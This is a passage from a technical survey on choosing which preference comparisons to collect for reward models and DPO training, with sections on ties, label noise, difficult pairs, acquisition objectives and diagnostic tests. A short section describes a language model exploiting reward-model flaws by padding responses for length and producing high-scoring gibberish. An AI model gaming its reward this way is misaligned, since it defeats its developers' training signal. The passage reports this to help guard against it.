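With δ at 1, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.80 and a gap of 2.94 to 2.55, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.43. Forcing raters to choose is therefore less harmful than having them guess at a fixed rate, because they seldom see a tie when one response is far better. Liu, Ge and Zhu tested their corrections with language models as raters, since few human datasets record ties.

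Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs, each with the higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, doubled the DPO training data but made the trained model worse. Adding tied pairs also worsened results when the task was summarising Reddit posts.

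The models trained with ties stayed closer to their starting point. The theory predicts this, because DPO should leave the odds between two responses unchanged when each wins half the time. Chen and colleagues then marked these pairs as ties and used two versions of DPO that allow a tie as a third answer, and the extra pairs no longer lowered performance.

However, recording ties does not always help. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trained simulated robots on preference labels from an AI model that compares images. The robots did better when the researchers left out the pairs that the model had labelled equal. The model got 20–30% of its preferences wrong, so it may have labelled some pairs equal because it failed to detect a real difference.

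A label that records only which response won also leaves out how strong the preference was. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the paper used only the "much better" ones to test its models.

Contested comparisons cause a different problem, because majority voting exaggerates the preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short poem. If one randomly chosen person answers each comparison, the short poem wins 60% of the time and the fitted reward gap is 0.41, which correctly reflects the split. If five people vote and only the majority's choice goes into the data, the short poem wins 68% of the time and the gap rises to 0.77. More voters would widen it further. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*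 (2026) avoids this by training on the share of raters who chose each response.

The label also depends on who votes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers' and experts' answers in MultiPref, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, but their answers ranked the dataset's six language models in the same order. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so a developer who checks only the ranking could miss a disagreement that affects the reward model.

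### When difficult pairs hurt and when they help

Several studies have trained models on pairs of varying difficulty. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because the studies define a difficult pair differently.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's difficulty by how badly other models predict its label. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its error on the other half. They did this three times and ranked every pair by its average error. A model that gives the two responses equal odds has an error of 0.69, and a larger error means it favours the response marked as the loser. The hardest pairs in this ranking are therefore ones where the models' predictions contradict the label, not near-ties.

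Removing the harder pairs improved all four language models tested, on two datasets. For UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons, training used only the easiest half, ordered from easy to hard. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's. The last two columns adjust for response length, because the selected data tended to make responses longer.

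| Model | All pairs | Easiest half | All pairs, length-adjusted | Easiest half, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

To test whether wrong labels on the difficult pairs caused the drop in performance, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they conclude that the pairs were beyond the models' abilities. Larger models did tolerate more of them. Keeping 64% of the data worked best for a model with three billion parameters, compared with 81% for one with 14 billion. But the reversal test rules out only labels that are mostly backwards, because random labels would still be random after being reversed.

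In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) found that difficult pairs can help. They scored both responses with an already trained model, subtracted the loser's score from the winner's, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest results. Here too, pairs come first if the model scored the labelled loser higher, because their results are negative. On four datasets, reward models trained on this tenth scored 1.3 to 4 percentage points higher on RewardBench than those trained on a random tenth. Models trained with DPO also had length-adjusted win rates about one point higher.

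The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Qi and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method with a tenth of the data, and for DPO it did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs limits training to the simplest examples and gives poor results. The easiest tenth of a dataset may teach too little even if the easiest half is better than the whole. The studies also used different models to measure difficulty, and a strong model's disagreements with the labels may point to more useful pairs.

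Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, studied actual near-ties, identified by the gap between an AI judge's ratings. They trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and performance fell as the ratings got closer. One suspected cause is that near-identical responses can make DPO lower the probability of both.

They then used DPO only on the clearer pairs and trained the model to imitate the preferred response in the rest. This worked better than using DPO on all the pairs. Imitation ignores the rejected response, so the gain came from good writing in the near-ties and not from the judge's choice between the two responses. A developer who plans to use near-ties this way does not need to pay a rater to compare them.

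Results with simulated robots are more favourable to uncertain questions. In *B-Pref* (2021), selecting questions by disagreement or entropy taught a four-legged robot better than other methods, even though those methods got clearer answers. *B-Pref* suggests that the uncertain questions were informative enough to make up for the less clear answers. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found only partial support for the same idea in language models. It also found that training on pairs with small gaps tended to move the model less from its starting point, which may explain part of any benefit from such pairs.

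### Training on an unusual mix of questions

Even if raters answer every comparison correctly, the selected comparisons may not resemble the prompts that the system will receive in use. A reward model that can represent the true scores exactly will still learn them, given enough answers and a selection that covers those prompts. Otherwise, the model will fit the kinds of comparison that raters answered most often at the expense of the rest.

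Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove this for DPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They give an example with three responses, whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1, and a language model with a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and leaves the third in between.

If raters compare each pair equally often, DPO scores the second response 0.85 above the first, close to the true gap of 1. But suppose an acquisition objective selects the pair of first and third responses ten times as often as each other pair. Raters usually prefer the first response to the third, so DPO raises the first, which automatically lowers the second. DPO then scores the first response 0.8 above the second, although the second is the best of the three. This reversal begins when the first and third responses are compared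 about 3.6 times as often as each other pair, and it persists even with unlimited, perfectly representative answers for every pair.

Differences in people's preferences can have the same effect, because no single set of scores fits everyone. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), increasing one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reversed DPO's preference between two other responses.

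These examples are mathematical, but Mindermann and colleagues measured the shift in an image dataset they built, in which 80% of the pictures came from a fifth of the categories. Rules that favour hard examples picked more pictures from the rare categories than random selection did, although those categories mattered less for accuracy on a typical picture.

Reweighting the answers can correct the mix of questions. Suppose medical prompts make up 10% of ordinary use but 40% of the selected questions. Giving each medical answer a weight of 0.25 and every other answer a weight of 1.5 restores the original balance. In the example with three responses, giving each answer about the over-asked pair a weight of 0.1 makes the second response rank highest again.

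Reweighting makes the estimates less precise. In the medical example, 2,000 reweighted answers would give about the same precision as 1,450 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also cannot supply answers to questions that raters were never asked, or fix answers that they guessed. A rule that always takes the top-ranked comparisons gives the rest no chance of selection, so the developer has to select partly at random for the weights to work.

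Mindermann and colleagues tested such a correction. One rule picked the images that would change the model most. Another drew images at random but was more likely to draw those images, and gave them less weight in training to compensate.

| Image dataset, with 10% of labels changed | Top-ranked images | Random draw with reweighting | Plain random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23% | 84% | 85% |
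| CIFAR-100 | 4% | 48% | 50% |
| CINIC-10 | 16% | 79% | 78% |

The corrected rule recovered almost all the lost accuracy but ended up no better than random selection. Mindermann and colleagues' method did better than both without reweighting, so an unrepresentative training set is not always harmful. These results come from images, so any claim that reweighting would work as well for human preferences is an inference.

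### How the language model exploits the errors

The next stage of training can magnify or cancel these errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a language model learns slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses it is likely to write. The minimum training time scales with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. Halving every score gap cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises this minimum by about 60%.

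Developers usually rescale the scores before training, which cancels any shrinkage that affects all gaps between scores equally. Rescaling doesn't change the order of responses, so it can't fix a reward model that gives accuracy too little weight relative to friendliness.

DPO has no separate scores to rescale, but its β setting controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β at 1, if a response wins 95% of the time, training should multiply its likelihood relative to its rival by 19. If guessing reduces the win rate to 81.5%, the factor falls to 4.4. A developer can offset this by lowering β, but that also strengthens the effect of every wrong preference.

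Learned biases, such as favouring length, are more dangerous than shrunken score gaps because the language model can exploit them repeatedly. In the earlier example, the reward model gave 2.00 for quality and 1.32 for length. If it gives another 1.32 each time a response gets longer by the same amount, two rounds of padding add 2.64, which is more than the 2.00 for turning a bad response into a good one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models typically memorise wrong labels, and that training the language model on their scores amplifies the errors.

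In the project that Gleave and Irving describe, training without a penalty for drifting from the original model produced gibberish with high scores. Asking raters to choose between two garbled responses would not prevent this, because their answers could only rank one piece of gibberish above another. A comparison between a garbled response and a readable one would teach the reward model that gibberish is worse than ordinary text.

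## What the answers are meant to improve

Some of the studies that disagree about which comparisons to ask are trying to improve different things. Most have one of four aims:

- to order every pair in the pool correctly;
- to estimate the reward function's parameters, such as the weight on each feature, which is the aim behind volume removal, information gain and D-optimal design;
- to find the best behaviour, such as a robot's route or a reply to a prompt;
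- to produce good data for fine-tuning a model, for example with DPO.

A comparison that serves one aim can be useless for another. Suppose a developer is building a customer-service assistant, and the pool includes some poems left over from another project. The table shows whether an answer to each of four comparisons would help.

| Comparison | What the developer doesn't know | Parameters | Ordering every pair | Best behaviour | Fine-tuning data |
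|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rhyming poem and an unrhymed one | Which the rater prefers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A formal reply and a casual one | Which the rater prefers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A blank reply and one in the wrong language | Which is worse | Yes | Yes | No | Very little |
| An accurate reply and an inaccurate one | How strongly the rater prefers accuracy | Yes | No | No | Yes |

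The last row holds only if accuracy never conflicts with anything else. If the assistant sometimes has to choose between an accurate, curt reply and a friendly, vague one, which reply is better depends on the strength of the preference, so that strength matters for behaviour as well as for ordering pairs.

Two identical replies would get a "no" in every column. Even DPO learns nothing from them, because it would have to make the same text both more and less likely. It is therefore a mistake under all four aims for uncertainty sampling and volume removal to give identical options their top score.

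### Information that changes no decision

Suppose a rater either likes or dislikes rhyme, and either likes or dislikes formality, with all four combinations equally likely. The rater picks the poem they prefer 95% of the time and the tone they prefer 80% of the time. The poem question has an information gain of 0.71 bits and the tone question 0.28 bits, so a program that maximises information gain selects the poem question first.

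The assistant never writes poems, so the rater's answer about rhyme won't change its behaviour. One answer about tone raises the chance that the assistant uses the rater's preferred tone from 50% to 80%. If the pool contained questions about 20 irrelevant preferences like the one about rhyme, the program would ask about all 20 before it asked about tone.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A robot has time for only a few moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

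One method keeps a set of policies (ways of behaving) that might be the best. It finds the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals most about that difference. In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, its behaviour fell short of the best possible by 2.4 points with this method, 11.8 with questions chosen at random and 13.3 with questions chosen for information gain about the reward. The method did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall.

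Those questions asked for ratings of single clips. When the method asked for comparisons instead, it did better than random selection on average across eight standard tasks, but worse on a few of them. It is also slow, taking about 40 hours for a run in the corridor, compared with two or three for the simpler rules.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting drives fell into a few clusters, because many different weights led to much the same drive. Their rule selects from pairs of drives that are each the best under some plausible reward function, and picks the pair for which acting on the wrong function would be the worst mistake.

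In the simplest driving task, information gain recovered the weights more accurately than the new rule, but the two methods produced about equally good driving. In two tasks with more features, the new rule found good behaviour sooner. Its questions were also easier, with simulated raters answering 94% of them correctly in the simplest task, compared with 84% for information gain. A mistake is serious only when the difference in reward is large, so a developer who cares about behaviour has a reason to ask about clear differences even if raters always answer correctly.

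The best argument for learning the parameters anyway is that they carry over to new uses. A preference about rhyme, for example, will matter if the company later sells greeting cards. Lindner and colleagues accept that their method may not produce a reward model that generalises well. The evidence on whether learning the parameters helps with new uses is mixed. When Wilde and colleagues moved the other car to new starting positions, the error in the learned drive predicted performance much better (a correlation of 0.92) than the error in the weights did (0.28). But when a mobile robot had to travel between new places, neither error predicted performance, because the program had learned about only part of the building from each journey.

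### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal, Bıyık and colleagues (2024) let the developer define which differences between reward functions matter. They argue that maximising information gain wastes questions on identifying every parameter exactly, when many parameters may produce the same behaviour.

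The developer supplies a function f(R, R′) that measures how alike two reward functions are in the respects that matter. Ideally, a question would be chosen to make the learned function as similar as possible to the true one. Since the true function is unknown, the program draws two candidates at random and treats one as the truth and the other as the estimate. It asks the question with the highest value of

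Σ P(q) × E[f(R, R′) | q]

where the sum covers the rater's possible answers q, and the expectation covers pairs of candidates drawn after the program has updated on that answer.

In the customer-service example, let f be 1 if two candidate reward functions favour the same tone and 0 otherwise. Two random candidates agree half the time, and the question about poems doesn't change that. After the question about tone, one tone has a probability of 80%, so two candidates agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and the program therefore asks about tone. An empty comparison leaves the agreement unchanged for any choice of f.

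Bayes' rule makes the calculation manageable by letting the program reuse one sample of candidates for every possible question and answer. Information gain is a special case in which f rewards certainty about the parameters themselves.

Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. One measures how well each function predicts the choices that the other implies. Another compares the relative rewards that the two functions give to a set of trajectories. The third, EPIC distance, ignores differences between reward functions that cannot change which behaviour is best. They tested these versions in three settings:

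- an artificial problem with 15 features, most of which were distributed differently in the questions and in later use;
- a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, where the questions showed one model of arm and the reward function was meant for another;
- Reddit comments, where the program asked about posts in a forum for veterinary advice and then had to judge writing in a philosophy forum.

Every version tested beat information gain in every setting, with reported improvements of up to 85%. The version that matched the measure of success usually performed best, but on the Reddit comments the version based on predicting choices did best on both measures.

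All three settings involved a move from one domain to another. The new rules used examples from the second domain to choose questions, while information gain did not. The results are good evidence that using these examples helps, but they don't show how large the advantage would be if the questions already resembled the eventual use. The raters were simulated and about 95% accurate, and the study scored the reward functions by their similarity to the true ones, without training a system on them.

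### Predicting the answers that matter

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, make the same complaint about information gain in classification. Their alternative, expected predictive information gain, measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about a different answer. Applied to comparisons, it is

H(q\*) − H(q\* | q)

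averaged over comparisons drawn at random from those the system will need to judge, where q is the answer to the question under consideration and q\* is the answer to the randomly drawn one. If the assistant will only ever have to judge tone, the question about poems scores zero and the question about tone scores 0.10 bits. As *When, Where, How* (2026) points out, the score for a given target is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the prediction.

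Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that a program can gain unlimited information overall but almost none about the predictions it needs to make. Suppose a program is learning an unknown curve, needs to predict it only between 0 and 1, and assumes that the curve's values at distant points are almost unrelated. If it measures the curve at many points far from that interval and from one another, each measurement reveals something new about the curve. The total information grows without limit, while what the program learns about the interval shrinks to nothing.

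Large pools make this more likely because they contain more oddities. In a simple artificial problem with a pool of 100,000 examples, information gain chose extreme cases and did far worse than random selection, while the predictive version did well. The predictive version also had a large lead when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. It still did well when the researchers drew the target examples from the pool itself, without specifying which digits mattered.

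This approach might help with garbled text (comparison E), which information gain ranks level with comparison B in the running example, but that depends on how the reward model generalises. If the model treats preferences about garbled text as unrelated to preferences about ordinary prose, an answer to E gives no information about ordinary prose, and E scores zero. But if there are only two candidate functions, as in the original example, an answer to E seems to show which one is true, and therefore how the rater would answer B. E and B then tie again at 0.55 bits. Drawing the targets from a pool with a lot of garbled text would also raise E's score.

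The predictive measure also takes more computation than information gain in classification, and *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that it ignores what an answer reveals about a model's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it learns. The measure's advantage may be smaller for linear models, where reducing uncertainty about the parameters usually reduces uncertainty about the predictions. But information gain still did worse than the predictive measure on Ellis and colleagues' artificial problem, which was linear.

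### Questions about what the system does now

A reward model can become more accurate overall without helping the system that is learning from it. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated agent to cross a square to a goal. Whether clips were selected by disagreement or at random, they often showed movements that the agent's current policy would rarely make, so the answers improved the reward model in places the agent no longer went.

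Their remedy is to choose clips at random from the agent's most recent attempts, usually the last ten. With 100 answers, a simulated walker trained with their full method scored 803, compared with 389 for a standard method that selects by disagreement and 949 for training on the true reward. The full method also changes how the agent reuses its experience and how the reward model uses each answer, so the gain can't be attributed to the new questions alone. But changing only the questions still improved performance considerably on all three tasks tested. Taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history made the results worse.

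Scripted raters answered most of the questions. In a small test with 100 human answers, the full method again did better. Hu and colleagues also found that drawing from fewer than ten attempts did not always help, perhaps because the clips became too similar. A rule that stays close to current behaviour can therefore produce the near-identical clips that other objectives are designed to avoid.

The problem arises when a system keeps learning from old recordings. Methods that collect feedback only on fresh behaviour don't have it, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For language models, the closest equivalent is a fixed set of responses from an earlier version of the model. This may partly explain why Asghari and colleagues' online versions, which kept generating new responses, did much better than their offline one.

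### What agreeing on an aim would settle

Much of the argument over near-ties is about aims. Putting every pair in the right order may take hundreds of answers about a single close pair, but a developer who only wants good responses loses very little by choosing the worse of the two. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) distinguish their own objective from XY-optimal design, which suits the search for a single winner.

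The disagreement over obvious comparisons is also partly about aims. Information gain measures what a developer would learn from an answer, while rules that favour clear differences are meant to produce good training pairs. A pair can be excellent training data even if the developer would learn little from asking a rater about it. The clearest example is the set of pairs from a large and a small Qwen model that Melikidze and colleagues tested, which worked well for DPO without a judge. If the winner is that predictable, the developer can train on the pair without asking a rater. Whether predicted labels are good enough is an empirical question, and AERO's were often wrong.

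Some studies disagree even when they share an aim. Shen and colleagues judged reward models largely by whether they ranked responses correctly, as did Zhao and Jun, yet D-optimal design came first in one study and stalled in the other. The two studies used different raters and pools.

Melikidze and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both aimed to train better models with DPO. Rules that favour wide gaps between responses clearly beat random selection in the first study but not consistently in the second. The first study used responses from 30 models of very uneven quality, while the second used responses from the model being trained, and these probably differed much less. Even the goal of a better model can include two separate aims, since some of Oh and colleagues' models won more comparisons but lost general ability.

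Lindner and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both want good behaviour, but they disagree about how closely questions should match what the system does now. Lindner and colleagues also ask about policies the system might adopt later, which helped on average but not in every task. Hu and colleagues keep the questions close to current behaviour and leave exploration to the learning algorithm. The better approach probably depends on how far current behaviour is from the best, which a developer cannot know in advance.

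The choice of aim also doesn't affect whether people can answer. A skipped comparison gives no preference to learn from under any of the four aims.

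## How to detect an objective that asks bad questions

A developer can check an acquisition objective before labelling starts, while raters are answering, and after training. Researchers have already used some of these checks, and the others are proposals that follow from the failures described so far.

### Before collecting labels

The cheapest test is to plant bad questions in the candidate pool and see whether the objective selects them. Four kinds are useful:

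- two identical responses;
- a response and a paraphrase of it;
- two responses whose words a program has shuffled into gibberish;
- two fluent responses to some other prompt.

In the earlier example, with a budget of 2,000 questions and a pool of 28,000, random selection would pick about 7% of the planted pairs. If the team plants 50 of each kind, random selection would pick three or four of each. An objective that picks more than that is worse than chance at avoiding that kind of question, and a good one picks almost none.

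One way to test an objective is to plant bad questions among the candidates and check whether it scores them highly. Identical pairs expose uncertainty sampling and volume removal, as a theorem by Bıyık and colleagues predicts. The other three kinds of planted question are proposals without such a proof. Paraphrases should expose vote counting, which can treat near-copies as valuable. Gibberish and off-topic responses should expose rules that favour unusual features, such as D-optimal design. The test misses bad questions unlike the planted ones, such as a choice between two proofs that no rater can follow. It also needs repeating whenever the reward model is retrained, because the scores change.

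The team can then plot each comparison's acquisition score against the size of its predicted score gap. If the points fall on a single curve, the objective depends only on the gap. Under uncertainty sampling, A, B, D and E from the running example share one point, with a gap of zero and a score of 1 bit. Under information gain, their scores range from 0 bits for A to 0.71 for B and E. If the curve rises with the gap, the objective has the opposite fault of favouring comparisons whose answers the model can already predict. The plot cannot separate B from E, because their predictions are the same. Using the plot this way is a proposal, but Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, map preference data in a related way, by the quality and variability of the responses.

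An objective that relies on uncertainty estimates is only as good as those estimates. *RewardUQ* tests them on comparisons that already have answers. It counts confident mistakes and measures how far the observed win rates fall outside the predicted ranges. If a group of comparisons has an average predicted upper limit of 60% but the first option wins 75% of the time, the error for that group is 15 percentage points. Estimates that do well on ordinary comparisons may still be poor for garbled text.

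Finally, someone should read the pairs the objective would select. The Google DeepMind team and Karamcheti and colleagues both examined examples by hand. If 10% of the selected pairs are garbled, a random sample of 30 will include at least one garbled pair 96% of the time. For a problem that affects 1% of the pairs, a sample needs about 300 to be as reliable. Mixing in pairs chosen at random instead of by the objective, without telling the reader which are which, guards against the reader seeing faults because they expect them. A reader will spot gibberish and near-copies at once but may miss contested comparisons, because someone with a clear preference may not realise that other people have the opposite one.

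### While raters are answering

The most useful precaution during collection is a random control arm, a share of the labelling budget spent on randomly chosen comparisons. Without one, a team that sees 62% agreement between raters cannot tell whether the objective picks bad comparisons or the whole task is hard.

The two arms should differ only in how the program chose the questions. Oh and colleagues kept the prompts, the starting model, the labelling budget and the training budget the same when they compared active and random selection. When people answer the questions, the raters and instructions should also be the same, and the questions should arrive in one shuffled queue. In their user study, Bıyık and colleagues mixed the questions from two objectives this way. One proposal is to replace one of those objectives with random selection and keep it running throughout a labelling project.

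Comparing against a control arm can miss problems in the pool itself. If half the pool is garbled, both arms will contain many garbled questions and may look alike, so the team has to check the share of garbled questions in each arm as well as the difference between them.

Raters also need separate answers for "equal" and "cannot tell", like those Christiano and colleagues offered. Giving two responses the same rating is a poor substitute for answering "equal" directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were the same.

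These options are less informative when the rater is an AI model. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, looked at pairs in which both responses contained made-up facts. People picked a winner in 53% of these pairs, while the AI judge picked one in 87%. A low rate of "cannot tell" from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that the questions are answerable.

### Repeating questions with the order swapped

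The swap test described earlier for AI judges can also be useful with human raters. *PARIKSHA* applied it to a random 10% of its comparisons. The people and the AI judge each gave the same verdict after the swap more than 90% of the time on average.

However, people may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, left human raters out of its swap test for this reason. Waiting before repeating a comparison reduces the problem. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons after three days, people favoured the same response in 74% of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", though these samples are small. A selected arm full of near-ties should show consistency closer to the lower figure.

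A single consistency figure can hide a problem. Zarei and colleagues sort swapped pairs from AI judges into four groups, and the same groups can be used for people. The table shows these groups for two invented objectives, each with 100 repeated questions.

| Result of the two answers | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner both times | 65 | 15 |
| "Equal" both times | 10 | 60 |
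| "Equal" once, a winner once | 10 | 10 |
| Winner reversed | 15 | 15 |

Raters answer consistently 75% of the time under both objectives. But the second mostly selects pairs that raters find equal, and only 15 of its 100 questions produce a stable winner. A team that also offers "cannot tell" as an option would need to count those answers separately.

If the program shuffles the order of every pair, the team can also check for position bias without repeating any questions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges favoured it, one of them in more than 60% of cases. Without proper shuffling, a preference for one position is hard to interpret. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response, but could not rule out that stronger models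 had written more of the second responses.

The combination of answers helps identify what kind of question an objective prefers. These are the patterns one would expect from the definitions, not measured results.

| Kind of comparison | Typical answer | Two raters | One rater, order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and useful | A winner | Agree | Same winner |
| Empty | "Equal" | Agree | "Equal" twice |
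| Near-tie | "Equal" or a winner | Often disagree | Often changes |
| Unanswerable | "Cannot tell" or a guess | Disagree if they guess | Often changes |
| Contested | A winner | Disagree | Same winner |

Swapping does not catch habits that have nothing to do with order, such as picking the longer response when unsure.

Response times can provide a little more evidence. If answers take twice as long in the selected arm, that arm yields half as many answers for the same annotator time, whatever its other merits. But a slow answer may reflect careful thought about a useful question, and a fast one may be a guess. The responses should also be of similar length in both arms for the times to be comparable. Comparing times between arms is a proposal, and on its own it cannot show that a question is bad.

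### How many comparisons the arms need

Suppose two raters answer each comparison, and they agree 76% of the time in the control arm and 62% of the time in the selected arm. The team wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the arms are really the same, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. The standard formula for the number of comparisons in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

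where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.62 and p₂ = 0.76, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2356 + 0.1824) / 0.0196 ≈ 167

or about 170. Since each comparison needs two answers, the test takes 680 answers, a third of a budget of 2,000. The team can still train on most of them.

A drop in agreement from 76% to 62% is large. If agreement is 50% on coin flips and 76% on the other selected questions, coin flips must make up more than half of the selected arm to cause that drop. A smaller share of coin flips takes far more comparisons to detect.

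| Agreement, control arm | Agreement, selected arm | Share of coin flips that would explain the drop | Comparisons per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 62% | 54% | 170 |
| 76% | 70% | 23% | 850 |
| 76% | 73.4% | 10% | 4,400 |

Agreement is good for detecting an objective that has gone badly wrong, but poor for detecting one that wastes a tenth of its questions. Skip rates are often more sensitive, because skips should be rare in the control arm. Distinguishing a skip rate of 2% from one of 10% takes about 140 comparisons per arm, with one answer to each.

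The skip rate and the agreement rate should be read together. If raters skip 60% of the selected questions and agree on 76% of the rest, someone who looks only at the agreement rate would see no problem.

The formula assumes the comparisons are independent. If a few raters answer most of them, or many share a prompt, the team needs more comparisons. It should also fix the sample size in advance, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant difference would raise the chance of a false alarm well above 5%.

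### After training

A proposed test for a rule that selects by disagreement is to collect answers to half of the selected comparisons, retrain the ensemble, and measure how far disagreement has fallen on the other half. The unanswered half is needed because a model can memorise answers without learning anything that applies to other comparisons. Disagreement that stays high suggests that the models lack the features they need, as the visual models did when they could not read text in pictures.

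Disagreement can fall even when the question is bad. In the running example, the variance of the two predictions for E drops from 0.20 to 0.04 after a single answer, exactly as it does for B, even though the answer to E was a guess. Asking a second person the same question is a better test, because the second answer would contradict the first half the time for E but only 9.5% of the time for B.

Another approach is to look at how a model's predictions change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced a map that places each labelled example by two numbers. If pₑ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer after pass e through the data, and there are E passes, then

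confidence = (1/E) Σ pₑ

and variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. A comparison with predictions of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 has a confidence of 0.81 and a variability of 0.13, so the model is learning it. One with predictions of 0.3, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25 has a confidence of 0.25 and a variability of 0.04. The model never learns it.

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether a model's low confidence in a label suggests that the label is wrong. When they reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about everyday situations, and retrained the model, its confidence in those labels fell. They then used confidence alone to flag examples in the original data, and two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the labels. Of the flagged examples, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of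 the others. In SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. People also tended to disagree about the low-confidence examples.

Low confidence alone doesn't justify deleting an example. A model trained on the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for one trained on a random third.

Karamcheti and colleagues used these maps to find the collective outliers described earlier. They split examples into four groups by confidence, at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and compared each objective's selections with random ones. A team with a control arm can make the same comparison using only the answers it has collected.

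Maps need some adjustment for preference data. With two possible answers, a confidence of 0.5 means that the model favours neither, so an empty comparison has a confidence of exactly 0.5 with no variability. Many reward models also train for only one pass, so there is nothing to average. Gao and colleagues instead measured difficulty on pairs that the model was not training on. They recorded the step after which DPO's score gap stayed above 0.4 in favour of the preferred response. Across 40 runs, with four language models and ten samples of training data for each, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, so the ranking is not an accident of one run.

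Measuring this at every step takes a lot of compute, but the held-out error described earlier gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.93. A smaller model can also do the ranking, though a seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a ranking from a three-billion-parameter model than with its own.

Pairs that a model learns late may still be useful. Pang and colleagues found that training progressed more slowly on pairs with similar ratings, so a short training run could make near-ties look unlearnable.

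### Testing the result

If the team keeps part of the control arm out of training, those comparisons can also serve as the reward model's test set. The right benchmark is a model trained on the same number of random comparisons. The team needs to decide in advance how to score ties. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* gives half credit for any prediction about a pair that people called equal.

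A test set of 340 comparisons measures an accuracy of 70% to within about five percentage points, so it will detect only large differences. It will also probably miss rare prompts. In Das and colleagues' example, one prompt in 10,000 is crucial, and a random test set of that size would include it only 3.4% of the time. A team that worries about medical emergencies has to write separate tests for them. The team should also test the final system's general abilities, as Oh and colleagues did.

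If results are poor, the team can retrain without the suspect comparisons. Karamcheti and colleagues set one precedent by removing outliers, but the closest precedent for preference data is the work of Gao and colleagues. When Gao and colleagues kept only the easier pairs, training from easy to hard made little difference compared with random order, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

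The retrained model also needs a control, because a smaller dataset can change performance by itself. The team should train another model with the same number of randomly chosen comparisons removed. If removing the suspect comparisons improves performance more than removing random ones, the suspect comparisons were doing harm. If removing them makes no difference, they were probably a waste of raters' time, and if it lowers performance, at least some were useful.

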